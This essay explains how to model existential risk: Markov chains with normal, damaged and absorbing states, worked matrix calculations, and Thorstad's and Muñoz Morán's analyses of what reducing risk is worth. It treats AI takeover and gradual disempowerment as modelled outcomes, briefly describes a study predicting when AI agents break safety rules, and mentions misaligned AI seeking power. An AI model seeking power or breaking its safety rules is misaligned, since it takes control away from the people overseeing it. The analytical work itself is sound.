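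Shared causes make two disasters in the same year more likely, but they can also make civilisation more likely to survive if the shared factor is uncertainty about the hazards' rates.

Suppose a world faces two fatal hazards, each equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year (invented figures). If the program draws the two rates independently, 40% of worlds survive a century. If the two rates are always equal, 48% survive. The average risk in the first year is the same in both cases, but more worlds survive the century in the second because correlation concentrates the danger in fewer worlds, and a world destroyed by one hazard can't be destroyed again by the other.

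For more than two hazards, a modeller can use the method that Sepulveda-Jimenez applies to the chance of an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years. The logarithm of each hazard's rate depends partly on a factor common to all the rates and partly on a factor of its own. In each run, the program draws one value for the common factor, which represents how dangerous the world is in general, and then a separate value for each individual factor. The modeller has to choose the weight of the common factor with little evidence. Running the program with no correlation and then with a very strong one shows how much this choice affects the result.

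### When one event changes another hazard

A catastrophe can make later ones more frequent, which the program models in step 3, or more harmful, which it models in step 4. Liu and colleagues write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, where the hazard is the physical threat. A nuclear war might not affect how often animal viruses jump to people. But if it destroys hospitals and leaves people hungry, the same virus will kill more of them. The program should then change the severity distribution but not the frequency of these outbreaks. If the war also leads desperate governments to build biological weapons, the program should raise the frequency of engineered pandemics.

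Some hazards decrease after a catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* points out that a pandemic severe enough to make society collapse would also stop progress towards transformative AI. A damaged world might have no working chip factories, so it couldn't build a more capable AI system.

Most of this apparent benefit of the catastrophe may only be delay. Suppose takeover-capable AI arrives when the technology clock reaches year 30. A catastrophe in year 10 destroys five years of progress and then stops the clock for ten years. The AI then arrives in calendar year 45, and the world spends the fifteen extra years exposed to the other hazards. A simulation that stopped after 40 years would show the catastrophe removing the whole risk of takeover.

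### Eleven of Ord's risks in one chain

Ismam's post, *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, describes a combined model with almost none of these connections. The world has one living state and eleven ways to leave it, all permanent. Their probabilities over a century range from one in a billion for stellar explosions to one in ten for AI. The model runs in continuous time instead of yearly steps.

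Ismam converted each of Ord's century estimates into a rate and assigned it a pattern over time. Eight of the rates are constant. The rate for nuclear war peaks around 2050 at twice its baseline, and the rates for climate change and AI grow exponentially. Ismam chose these patterns for demonstration and doesn't recommend them.

The total risk over the century is 17.8% however each risk is spread over the years, because the eleven chances of survival multiply to 82.2%. This is a little higher than Ord's estimate of one in six, or 16.7%. Rounding could explain the gap, and so could a positive correlation between the risks, which the multiplication leaves out.

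Ismam then removed nuclear war from the model. Ord's estimate for it is 0.1%, but there are three slightly different answers to how much it contributes:

| Measure | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war if it were the only risk | 0.100 |
| Chance that it is the catastrophe that actually happens | 0.095 |
| Fall in the total risk if nuclear war becomes impossible | 0.082 |

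The middle figure is lower than the top one because the risks compete, as described earlier. The bottom figure is lower still because preventing nuclear war saves a world for the century only if that world also avoids the other ten risks. The chance of avoiding those is about 82.2%, and 82.2% of 0.1% is 0.082%.

The differences are tiny here but would be large if the other risks were large. They also depend on the assumption that removing nuclear war leaves the other rates unchanged. If the threat of nuclear war makes AI races or pandemics more dangerous, the benefit of removing it would be greater than 0.082 points.

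Ismam suggests adding "elevated states", such as a world that is 3°C warmer and therefore more prone to war. An elevated state raises other hazards without being an existential catastrophe itself, so it works like the damaged state. If we add even one, we can no longer find the total risk by multiplying eleven numbers, because it now depends on how long the world spends in each state.

### A case worked by hand

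A model with two living states is still small enough to solve on paper. All the yearly rates below are invented:

| State this year | Normal next year | Damaged | Extinction | AI takeover | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.74% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Damaged | 10% | 89.5% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

Damage multiplies the hazards of extinction and totalitarian lock-in by five and leaves the hazard of takeover unchanged. We want to know how long a normal world lasts on average and how it ends.

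The standard method splits the table in two. The first two columns hold the moves between living states, which form the matrix Q. The other three hold the moves into absorbing states, which form the matrix R. Raising Q to the power k gives the chance of being in each living state after k years. If we add these chances over all years, starting with year 0, we get the average number of years that a world spends in each living state:

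N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. N is the *fundamental matrix*. The sum works like the ordinary series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x).

*Subtract Q from I.* The diagonal entries become the total yearly chance of leaving each state, and the others change sign:

| I − Q | Normal | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0126 | −0.01 |
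| Damaged | −0.10 | 0.105 |

The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two: 0.0126 × 0.105 − (−0.01) × (−0.10) = 0.001323 − 0.001 = 0.000323.

To invert the matrix, we swap the two diagonal entries, change the signs of the other two and divide everything by the determinant. For example, the top left entry of the inverse is 0.105 / 0.000323 = 325.08.

| Starting state | Years spent normal | Years spent damaged | Total |
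|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 325.08 | 30.96 | 356.04 |
| Damaged | 309.60 | 39.01 | 348.61 |

A normal world therefore lasts about 356 years on average, and spends about 9% of that time damaged.

*Multiply the years by the hazards.* This is the product NR. For lock-in, a world that starts out normal spends 325.08 years at 0.05% and 30.96 years at 0.25%, which gives 16.3% + 7.7% = 24.0%. The other outcomes work the same way:

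| How the world ends | From the normal state | From the damaged state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3.3% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| AI takeover | 65.0% | 6.2% | 71.2% |
| Lock-in | 16.3% | 7.7% | 24.0% |

The totals add up to 100% because the example has no safe state, so every world is eventually lost. Worlds spend only 9% of their time in the damaged state, but about a third of the lock-ins and a third of the extinctions happen there. With only the normal state's hazards, the average world would last 385 years and the share ending in lock-in would fall to 19%.

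Half of the worlds are gone after about 247 years. The average lifetime is higher, at 356 years, because a few worlds last a very long time. After one century, 68.8% of worlds are normal, 6.7% are damaged, 17.5% have ended in AI takeover, 5.8% in lock-in and 1.2% in extinction.

A world that starts out damaged has a 4.1% chance of being lost over the first ten years, compared with 2.6% for a normal one. This difference barely shows in long-run averages such as the 356 years. A world that starts out damaged lasts only seven years less on average, because most damaged worlds recover within a decade or so.

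*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the same algebra to predict when AI agents will break safety rules. Every living state in its model also leads to a violation eventually, so it compares the states by their risk over five steps. This risk is higher in the "mild" state (46.3%) than in the "critical" one (29.5%), partly because the mild state occurs mostly in types of task where agents always end up breaking the rules. Within each type of task, the critical state is more dangerous. A single damaged state could mislead in the same way if it mixes worlds recovering from a pandemic with worlds recovering from a nuclear war. If their hazards differ a lot, each needs its own state.

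### How many of the losses does damage cause?

In the example, a normal world has a 1% chance of becoming damaged each year and a 0.26% chance of being lost directly. It therefore has a 1/1.26 = 79% chance of suffering at least one non-fatal catastrophe before it is lost. Non-fatal catastrophes cause less than 79% of the losses, because most worlds that suffer one recover fully and are lost much later, from the normal state.

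*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that a catastrophe and a permanent loss in the same simulated history don't show that one led to the other. The modeller has to explain how the catastrophe contributed. Here we can do that by separating out the extra hazard:

| Group of worlds | Share of all worlds |
|---|---|
| Damaged at some time before the end | 79% |
| Lost while damaged | 15.5% |
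| Lost because of the extra hazard in damaged years | 7.4% |

The last figure comes from the 30.96 damaged years and the extra 0.24% a year of extinction and lock-in during them. It is the best of the three measures of what damage does in this model, although it still counts some worlds that would have been lost later anyway. A simulation has to save each world's whole history, not just its final state, to calculate any of the three.

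If we assume that damage stops AI development and set the takeover hazard in damaged years to zero, the average world lasts 379 years instead of 356, and the share lost to takeover falls from 71.2% to 69.2%. The effect is small because the world is damaged only 9% of the time and faces the original takeover hazard again after it recovers.

The calculation by hand works only when the rates stay constant. A constant takeover hazard of 0.2% a year for centuries describes a transition poorly, as explained in the section on AI. If the rates change on a known schedule, we can use a different matrix for each year and multiply them together. If the rates are uncertain, we can solve the model for each draw of the rates and average the final shares. Simulation is usually easier once the hazards depend on a technology clock, a crisis level and a history of past damage.

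### Adding the stages of disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment belongs in step 2, where the program can move the world forwards or backwards through the four stages described earlier. Normal and damaged worlds can each be at any of the four stages, so the model now has eight living states instead of two. Permanent loss of influence becomes a fourth absorbing state, which worlds enter only from stage 4.

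Suppose that worlds start at stage 1 and have a 5% chance of advancing each year. From stages 2 to 4, they also have a 5% chance of going back. If the stages have no effect on the other hazards, the final shares become:

| How the world ends | Without disempowerment | With disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4.8% | 2% |
| AI takeover | 71.2% | 27% |
| Lock-in | 24.0% | 9% |
| Gradual disempowerment | – | 62% |

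The average world now lasts about 135 years. The other three shares fall by more than half, although their yearly hazards haven't changed, because most worlds lose their influence before any of those three outcomes can happen. A modeller therefore shouldn't read a falling share as a falling hazard. The rates are invented, so these results don't indicate which outcome is most likely in reality.

In practice the stages would affect the other hazards. A world at stage 4 has handed its armies and power grids to AI systems, so a takeover attempt might be much more likely to succeed there than at stage 1. Non-fatal catastrophes could also move a world to a higher or lower stage. A war that destroyed data centres would force people to make decisions themselves again, while a pandemic might persuade governments to give AI systems emergency powers and never take them back. The program can represent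 moves in both directions by drawing a random change of stage after each non-fatal catastrophe, with different odds for each kind of catastrophe.

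## What reducing one risk is worth

To compare priorities, a modeller can change one input, solve the model again and see how much the chance of a good outcome rises. The modeller must first add a safe state to the example with normal and damaged worlds, because every world in it eventually ends badly.

### Adding a safe state

Suppose a normal world has a 0.5% chance each year of reaching existential security, while a damaged world has to recover first. This rate is invented, like all the others in the example. The yearly chance of leaving the normal state rises from 1.26% to 1.76%, and the determinant becomes 0.0176 × 0.105 − 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000848. We can then work out how many years a world spends in the normal state on average, and multiply by 0.5%:

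| Starting state | Years spent normal | Chance of ending secure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.105 / 0.000848 = 123.8 | 61.9% |
| Damaged | 0.10 / 0.000848 = 117.9 | 59.0% |

Extinction would cut the chance from 61.9% to zero. A non-fatal catastrophe cuts it to 59.0%, a loss about 4.8% as large. This is because each year a damaged world has a 10% chance of recovering and a 0.5% chance of ending in extinction, takeover or lock-in, so it fails to recover in 0.5/10.5 = 4.8% of cases. If it does recover, it regains its old prospects. Arepo's calculators give a much larger loss for a full collapse, 17% to 44% of the loss from extinction, partly because they allow for losses that outlast the recovery.

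A normal world faces a 0.26% yearly chance of a direct loss. It also has a 1% chance of becoming damaged, and 4.76% of damaged worlds never recover, which adds 0.0476%. The chance of ending secure is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.26 + 0.0476) = 61.9%, the same formula as for the shelter and the trench. The table shows how three permanent improvements change it:

| Change | Direct loss per year | Loss through damage per year | Chance of ending secure |
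|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26% | 0.0476% | 61.9% |
| Halve the takeover hazard | 0.16% | 0.0385% | 71.6% |
| Halve the rate of damage | 0.26% | 0.0238% | 63.8% |
| Double the speed of recovery | 0.26% | 0.0244% | 63.7% |

Halving the takeover hazard helps most because takeover causes most of the losses. Even preventing every non-fatal catastrophe would raise the chance only to 65.8%.

This ranking depends entirely on the invented inputs. If the takeover hazard were 0.02% instead of 0.2%, and damaged worlds had a 2% chance of recovering each year instead of 10%, the chance of ending secure would be 69.6%. Halving the takeover hazard would raise it only to 71.0%. Halving the rate of damage would raise it to 77.0%, and doubling the speed of recovery would raise it to 76.4%.

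The ranking also leaves out cost. With the original inputs, halving the takeover hazard adds about five times as much as halving the rate of damage, so it is the better choice only if it costs less than about five times as much.

The cost of reducing a risk is hard to estimate, but *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* describes a way to compare risks without it. Suppose governments care only about deaths in the near future and have already spent their money so that an extra dollar saves equally many lives whichever risk it goes to. A donor who cares about the long run can then compare risks by the share of long-run lives lost divided by the share of short-run lives lost. For extinction the ratio is 1, because both shares are 100%. The non-fatal catastrophe in the example loses 4.8% of long-run lives, so its ratio is about 0.5 if it kills 10% of people and 4.8 if it kills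 1%. The method works only if governments have spent this way, which seems unlikely for risks with no precedent.

### Why a high risk doesn't make prevention more valuable

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that a higher risk of extinction does not always make reducing that risk more valuable. He starts with a simple model by Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*.

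If each century has value v and carries a risk r of a fatal catastrophe, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which equals v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, an increase of f × r. Each world that we save gets this century's value plus the expected value of the rest:

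v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, and *r* cancels out. Halving a risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%. In the first case it saves 10% of worlds, each with an expected five centuries of value, and in the second it saves 1% of worlds, each with an expected fifty centuries.

When the risk is higher, removing it for this century saves more worlds, but those worlds are likely to be lost sooner because they face the same risk again next century. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century of value. This may still be well worth doing, but it isn't the astronomical benefit that some philosophers claim for reducing existential risk.

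If we remove a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fraction, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.01 × v/0.2, or 0.05 centuries, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5. The value of removing one particular hazard therefore depends on all the others. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that a constant extinction risk might be much lower than 0.1% a year. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks 0.1% is at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, removing a hazard of a given size is worth more, but removing a given fraction of the total risk for one century is still worth f × v.

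Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. People who care about their descendants can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but not the extinction of everyone. A family line of constant size should therefore discount the future at exactly the rate of extinction risk. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit in fifty years keeps 95% of its value, but at 2% it keeps only 36%. They conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it. This applies to investments that take decades to pay off. When the investment instead cuts this year's risk by a given fraction, a higher starting risk means the cut saves more worlds, which cancels the effect of heavier discounting, as in Thorstad's model.

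### A cut for one year or for good

How long a cut lasts matters much more than the starting risk. The next table halves a constant yearly hazard for different periods and shows how many years this adds to humanity's expected survival. Both hazards are invented:

| How long the hazard stays halved | Years added at 0.2% a year | Years added at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 4.8 |
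| 100 years | 47.6 | 31.7 |
| For good | 500 | 50 |

The first row is Thorstad's result in yearly form. In the last row, the higher hazard makes the cut worth a tenth as much. By Thorstad's formula, permanently cutting the risk r of every century by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century. At a risk of 20% a century, a cut of a tenth adds only five-ninths of a century's value, and a 90% cut adds 45 centuries' value.

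The 71.6% in the example with a safe state also depends on the cut being permanent. Halving the takeover hazard only in the first year saves 0.1% of worlds, and 61.9% of those later reach security, so the chance of ending secure rises by 0.06 percentage points instead of 9.7. A modeller who treats a five-year law as permanent will greatly overstate its value.

### If the danger is temporary

Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying high. If humanity is in a time of perils, the worlds we save have a much better future than he assumes. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a low level for good. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is now worth

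f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

*V* is the expected value of the future once the risk has fallen. The first term is the extra value within the dangerous period, which is at most one century's worth. The second term is the share of worlds saved, f × r, times their chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, times *V*.

*High risk, low reward* calculates the value of a 10% cut when the risk is 20% a century during the perils. The results are in centuries like this one:

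| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

With a constant risk, the same cut would be worth 0.1 centuries. The benefit is therefore very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. After fifty centuries at 20% risk per century, only about one world in 70,000 survives, so a safe future after that adds little value. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

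### Will the risk really fall?

Thorstad doubts that both conditions hold. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. To expect the risk to fall, they need a reason to think that humanity will soon learn to manage it.

One proposed reason is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and argues that the specific changes people suggest are too small. For example, if countries acted as one, they would consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But India and China each contain over 15% of the world's population, so counting everyone would make preventing extinction less than seven times as important to either country.

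Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, offers another argument for a time of perils. Thorstad considers it one of the best, but objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks from engineered pathogens and dangerous AI come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

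Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and eruptions, but Ord puts the total risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 a century. Establishing settlements light years apart would take far longer, so any protection from that distance would come too late to keep the time of perils short.

These are good reasons not to take a fall in risk for granted, but Thorstad leaves out what may be the most influential argument for expecting one. On this argument, advanced AI could end the time of perils by controlling the other dangers. Another report from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists 18 premises that the argument may need. They include the claims that some misaligned AI systems would seek power, that a well-aligned system could keep all other risks low indefinitely, and that the resulting future would be good. According to the report, it is reasonable to give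 the whole argument a low probability because every premise is disputed. Growiec and Prettner think it isn't clear in advance whether advanced AI would raise or lower the other risks.

A long list of premises can make an argument look weaker than it is. If each of the 18 premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 15% chance that all were true. But the premises are related, and the report accepts that some may not be necessary. Even an unlikely case can also greatly raise the average value of reducing risk. With a 1% chance of the case worth 160 centuries and a 99% chance of constant risk, a 10% cut in risk is worth 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times as much as under constant risk alone. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely case, so a reader who is wary of relying on small probabilities of huge benefits has reason to doubt the result.

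### Twenty combinations of risk and growth

Thorstad's basic model also assumes that every century has the same value. If each century's value instead grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/r rather than f × v. A 10% cut is worth half a century when the risk is 20% a century, and fifty centuries when it is 0.2%. Faster growth increases the value of a cut most when the risk is low, so high risk again makes prevention less valuable.

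Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for Rethink Priorities, extends this work. Its model measures time in years instead of centuries and combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth, giving twenty scenarios. It also adds *persistence*, the number of years a cut in risk lasts.

In one example, the chance of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for the first five years adds 28.6 years of value in a 10,000-year simulation, because it saves about 0.56% of worlds, each with an expected future of roughly 5,100 years. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year after the first century, the same cut would add only 2.5 years.

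The next table shows the value of a much smaller cut that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, measured in years of a world like today's. Cubic growth could describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, while logistic growth is fast at first and then levels off:

| Growth in value | Constant risk, 5-year cut | Time of perils, 5-year cut | Time of perils, 50-year cut |
|---|---|---|---|
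| None | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Linear | 0.003 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Quadratic | 0.025 | 182 | 1,820 |
| Cubic | 0.34 | 54,600 | 546,000 |
| Logistic | 180 | 8,620 | 86,200 |

In a time of perils, a cut in risk that lasts five years is worth about six million times as much with cubic growth as with no growth. Making the cut last fifty years instead of five multiplies its value by ten. The growth assumption, which nobody can test, therefore affects the value of a cut far more than anything a policy could change.

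Making a cut in risk last longer has diminishing returns when the yearly risk and value are constant, because the world is less likely to have survived to benefit in later years. In that case, extending a cut from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán suspects that few cuts last more than fifty years, since governments repeal laws and technology changes. Someone might also have taken the same action later anyway. If a government adopts a safety rule today that it would otherwise have adopted in four years, a modeller should credit today's decision with only those four years of lower risk.

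Rethink Priorities also treats the time of perils as one case of a wider *great filters* hypothesis, in which several dangerous periods alternate with safer ones. Muñoz Morán finds that adding a second dangerous period lowers the value of a five-year cut in risk by about a fifth.

A commenter on Muñoz Morán's post objected that the long-run risk of 0.01% a year is too high, because it gives humanity practically no chance of lasting another million years. Another pointed to Shulman's guess of one in a million per century. That guess would make a 10% cut in risk worth 16,000 centuries in Thorstad's formula, assuming two dangerous centuries at 20% risk each. This is a hundred times the largest figure in his table. The value of prevention depends heavily on how high the risk will be thousands of years from now.

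Muñoz Morán leaves partial catastrophes for future work. The model has no damaged state, so it can't measure the value of faster recovery or of preventing a war that most people would survive. To compare these benefits with the value of preventing extinction, a modeller could add the growth patterns and persistence to a model with normal, damaged and secure states.

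## How these models go wrong and how to check them

A model can run without errors and still give a wrong answer if its assumptions are wrong. A reader can often find the mistake by changing one assumption and running the model again.

### Calling a state permanent without a reason

Some modellers describe how bad a collapse would be and then set its exit rate to zero without giving any argument about recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, because a collapse can last a very long time and still be recoverable.

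To test the assumption that a collapsed world never recovers, we can give the collapsed state a small chance of recovery, such as 0.1% a year, and run the model again. If the result changes noticeably, the modeller needs to justify the assumption.

It is also easy to confuse the chance of a permanent collapse with the chance that a collapse, if it happens, will be permanent. If the chance of a collapse is 10% and the chance that it would be permanent is 20% (invented figures), the chance of a permanent collapse is 2%, not 20%.

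Some models wrongly treat recovery as success. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that "recovery" has no standard definition, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains the technology to cause its own collapse, but nothing beyond that. A civilisation that has recovered in this sense is back at the start of its dangerous period.

### Using one average for an uncertain rate

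Averaging the possible hazards before running the model makes long-run survival look too unlikely. A program has this problem if it uses the same hazard in every run even though the true value is unknown. To see how much this matters, the modeller can replace that hazard with two others that average to it, and draw one of them at random for each run.

Averages can also mislead when a model multiplies several uncertain steps. In an invented example, a catastrophe needs four steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, but the median is only 0.81%. About two-thirds of the average comes from the one case in 16 in which all four probabilities are 90%.

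The average risk is the right answer to how likely the catastrophe is, because we don't know which case we are in. The modeller should report it together with the spread. Bates, however, concludes in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" for this kind of calculation. The essay's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and it finds that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

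Multiplying a group's median answers causes a different problem, which Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out for surveys about AI in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 1%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, which have a median of 9%. It is safer to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median.

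### Stretching a century's estimate over a thousand years

If the risk stays at Ord's one in six per century, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is 84%. With the fifty-year time of perils used earlier, the chance is 38%. If the hazard peaks and returns to zero within sixty years, the chance is 16.7%. All three models give one in six for the first century, so we can't use Ord's estimate to choose between them.

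In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez carried out a more elaborate version of this comparison. The question was how likely human civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and the paper calls it "deliberately ill-posed". It compares three structures:

- a time of perils;
- a Markov chain with competing risks, in which the world can pass through several phases before it collapses, as in the four-stage example of gradual disempowerment;
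- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how the world's capabilities and its governance develop.

Sepulveda-Jimenez gave the rates a range of starting values and used our species' survival record to limit the natural hazard, the only rate that the evidence constrains tightly. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updated the models on the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. Depending on the model's structure, the median probability of collapse ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.49, equivalent to constant hazards of about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,500 a year. The results varied more between structures than within any one of them.

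This is less surprising than it sounds, because the forecasts stop at 2100 and more than 900 of the thousand years come later. The forecasts were also about extinction, whereas the models predict unrecoverable collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter to link the two outcomes, but the forecasts barely changed its starting value, so any link between them is an assumption.

The paper's abstract is on a listing site, with no journal named and no sign of peer review, so neither the 0.01 nor the 0.49 is safe to rely on. The abstract also labels the lowest figure "post-alignment". If that means people have already learned to control advanced AI, part of the gap between the figures exists because they measure different things. The general point holds without the paper, since simple arithmetic on Ord's estimate gave results anywhere from 16.7% to 84%.

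### Counting one event twice

One warning sign is that people's estimates for separate hazards add up to more than their own estimate of the total risk. The hazards may overlap, but people also tend to give higher probabilities when they estimate the parts of a risk one by one, an effect called *unpacking bias*.

To tell the two apart, a reader can try a few cases that could fit several hazards, such as a virus that someone makes with a chatbot's help during a war. If the model and the forecasts behind it both put each case under the same single hazard, and the total is still too high, the forecasters are probably inconsistent.

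### Treating hazards as independent

Gerig and colleagues show that this assumption alone can make survival look unlikely. They consider several independent threats and treat every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each. The average chance of surviving one threat is then 50%, and the average chance of surviving five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, before any other evidence. Splitting pandemics into natural and engineered ones would halve the estimated chance of survival, even with no new information about pandemics.

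A simple test is to split one hazard in two and run the model again. The overall risk should stay the same. If it rises, the result depends on how finely the modeller divided the hazards.

The choice of method can also lead a modeller to treat hazards as independent. A *fault tree* traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, but it handles shared causes poorly. A *Bayesian network* links each event to the events that make it more or less likely, so it can include a war that raises several hazards at once. But the modeller has to supply a probability for every link, and Beard and colleagues warn that with little evidence the result depends heavily on the starting guesses.

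### Reading extinction off the end of a curve

A model is flawed if its extinctions come from the far end of a severity curve and nobody has described how the last survivors would die. A modeller can check for this by capping the curve at the largest event that has a known mechanism and measuring how much the extinction risk falls, since that part of the risk came from the choice of curve.

Even for well-recorded hazards, estimates that extrapolate far beyond the record are poor. Beard and colleagues quote the geophysicist Love, who compared two estimates for a great solar storm like the one in 1859 and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

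The same fault can go unnoticed in a forecast. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the example of someone who assigns a 5% chance to a major pandemic by 2100 and also a 5% chance to extinction from a pandemic by then, which implies that every major pandemic would kill everyone.

Asking for a mechanism can also raise an estimate that is too low. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and then which properties such a disease would need. All but one stopped calling it impossible. The remaining expert argued that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

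### Reporting more precision than the evidence allows

The previous section's example with a safe state gave a 61.9% chance of ending secure. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. All the ranges are invented:

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Chance of ending secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of reaching security | 0.5% | 0.05% to 5% | 14% to 94% |
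| Yearly takeover hazard | 0.2% | 0.02% to 2% | 82% to 18% |
| Yearly chance of recovery | 10% | 1% to 50% | 46% to 65% |
| Yearly chance of damage | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 65% to 50% |

The chance of reaching security is the input that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. The table shows that the decimal in 61.9% is false precision.

Blanco and colleagues made a table of this kind for their seven scenarios with collapses. The yearly hazard mattered most in the one scenario where outside shocks, rather than exhausted resources, caused most of the collapses. The share of technology that survived a collapse made almost no difference in any scenario.

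Changing one input at a time misses the combined effect of changing several. In the example, raising the rate of damage to 5% lowers the result by 12 percentage points, and slowing recovery to 1% lowers it by 16. Doing both lowers it by 41, because the world is damaged more often and stays damaged for longer. A good sensitivity table therefore includes a few rows in which two inputs change together.

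Close agreement can give a false impression of precision too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who answered the same question gave answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models' answers are far from independent.

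Surveys of people can be just as misleading if we ignore who took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 people, but they had all chosen to attend a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their estimates were also conditional on AI development continuing unimpeded.

An estimate of exactly zero rules out extinction entirely, so a few such estimates can determine a model's long-run result. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 5 of 157 forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at zero. If a program picks one forecaster per run and extends that person's rate indefinitely, extinction can never happen in about 3% of runs. Over a long enough horizon, nearly all the runs that avoid extinction use those five forecasts.

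### How good are the methods behind the inputs?

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on *rigour* (how well a method uses the available evidence), *uncertainty* (how well it handles doubt), *accessibility* (how easily a small research group can apply it) and *utility* (how useful the results are for decisions):

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
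|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
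| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on everything. Nearly half of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured questioning of experts, especially for AI. In the *Delphi technique*, for example, experts answer in several rounds. Between rounds, they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

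They also want researchers to explain their reasoning and, like climate scientists, to state separately how likely something is and how confident they are. They think many researchers avoid this because admitting doubt makes them look less credible. The review came out before the 2022 tournament, which used several of the review's recommended techniques. The tournament barely changed either side's views, so better questioning may help describe a disagreement without resolving it.

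Baum replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that, by these ratings, the methods that give the best results are the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) but argued that researchers could easily improve both the methods' results and their usability.

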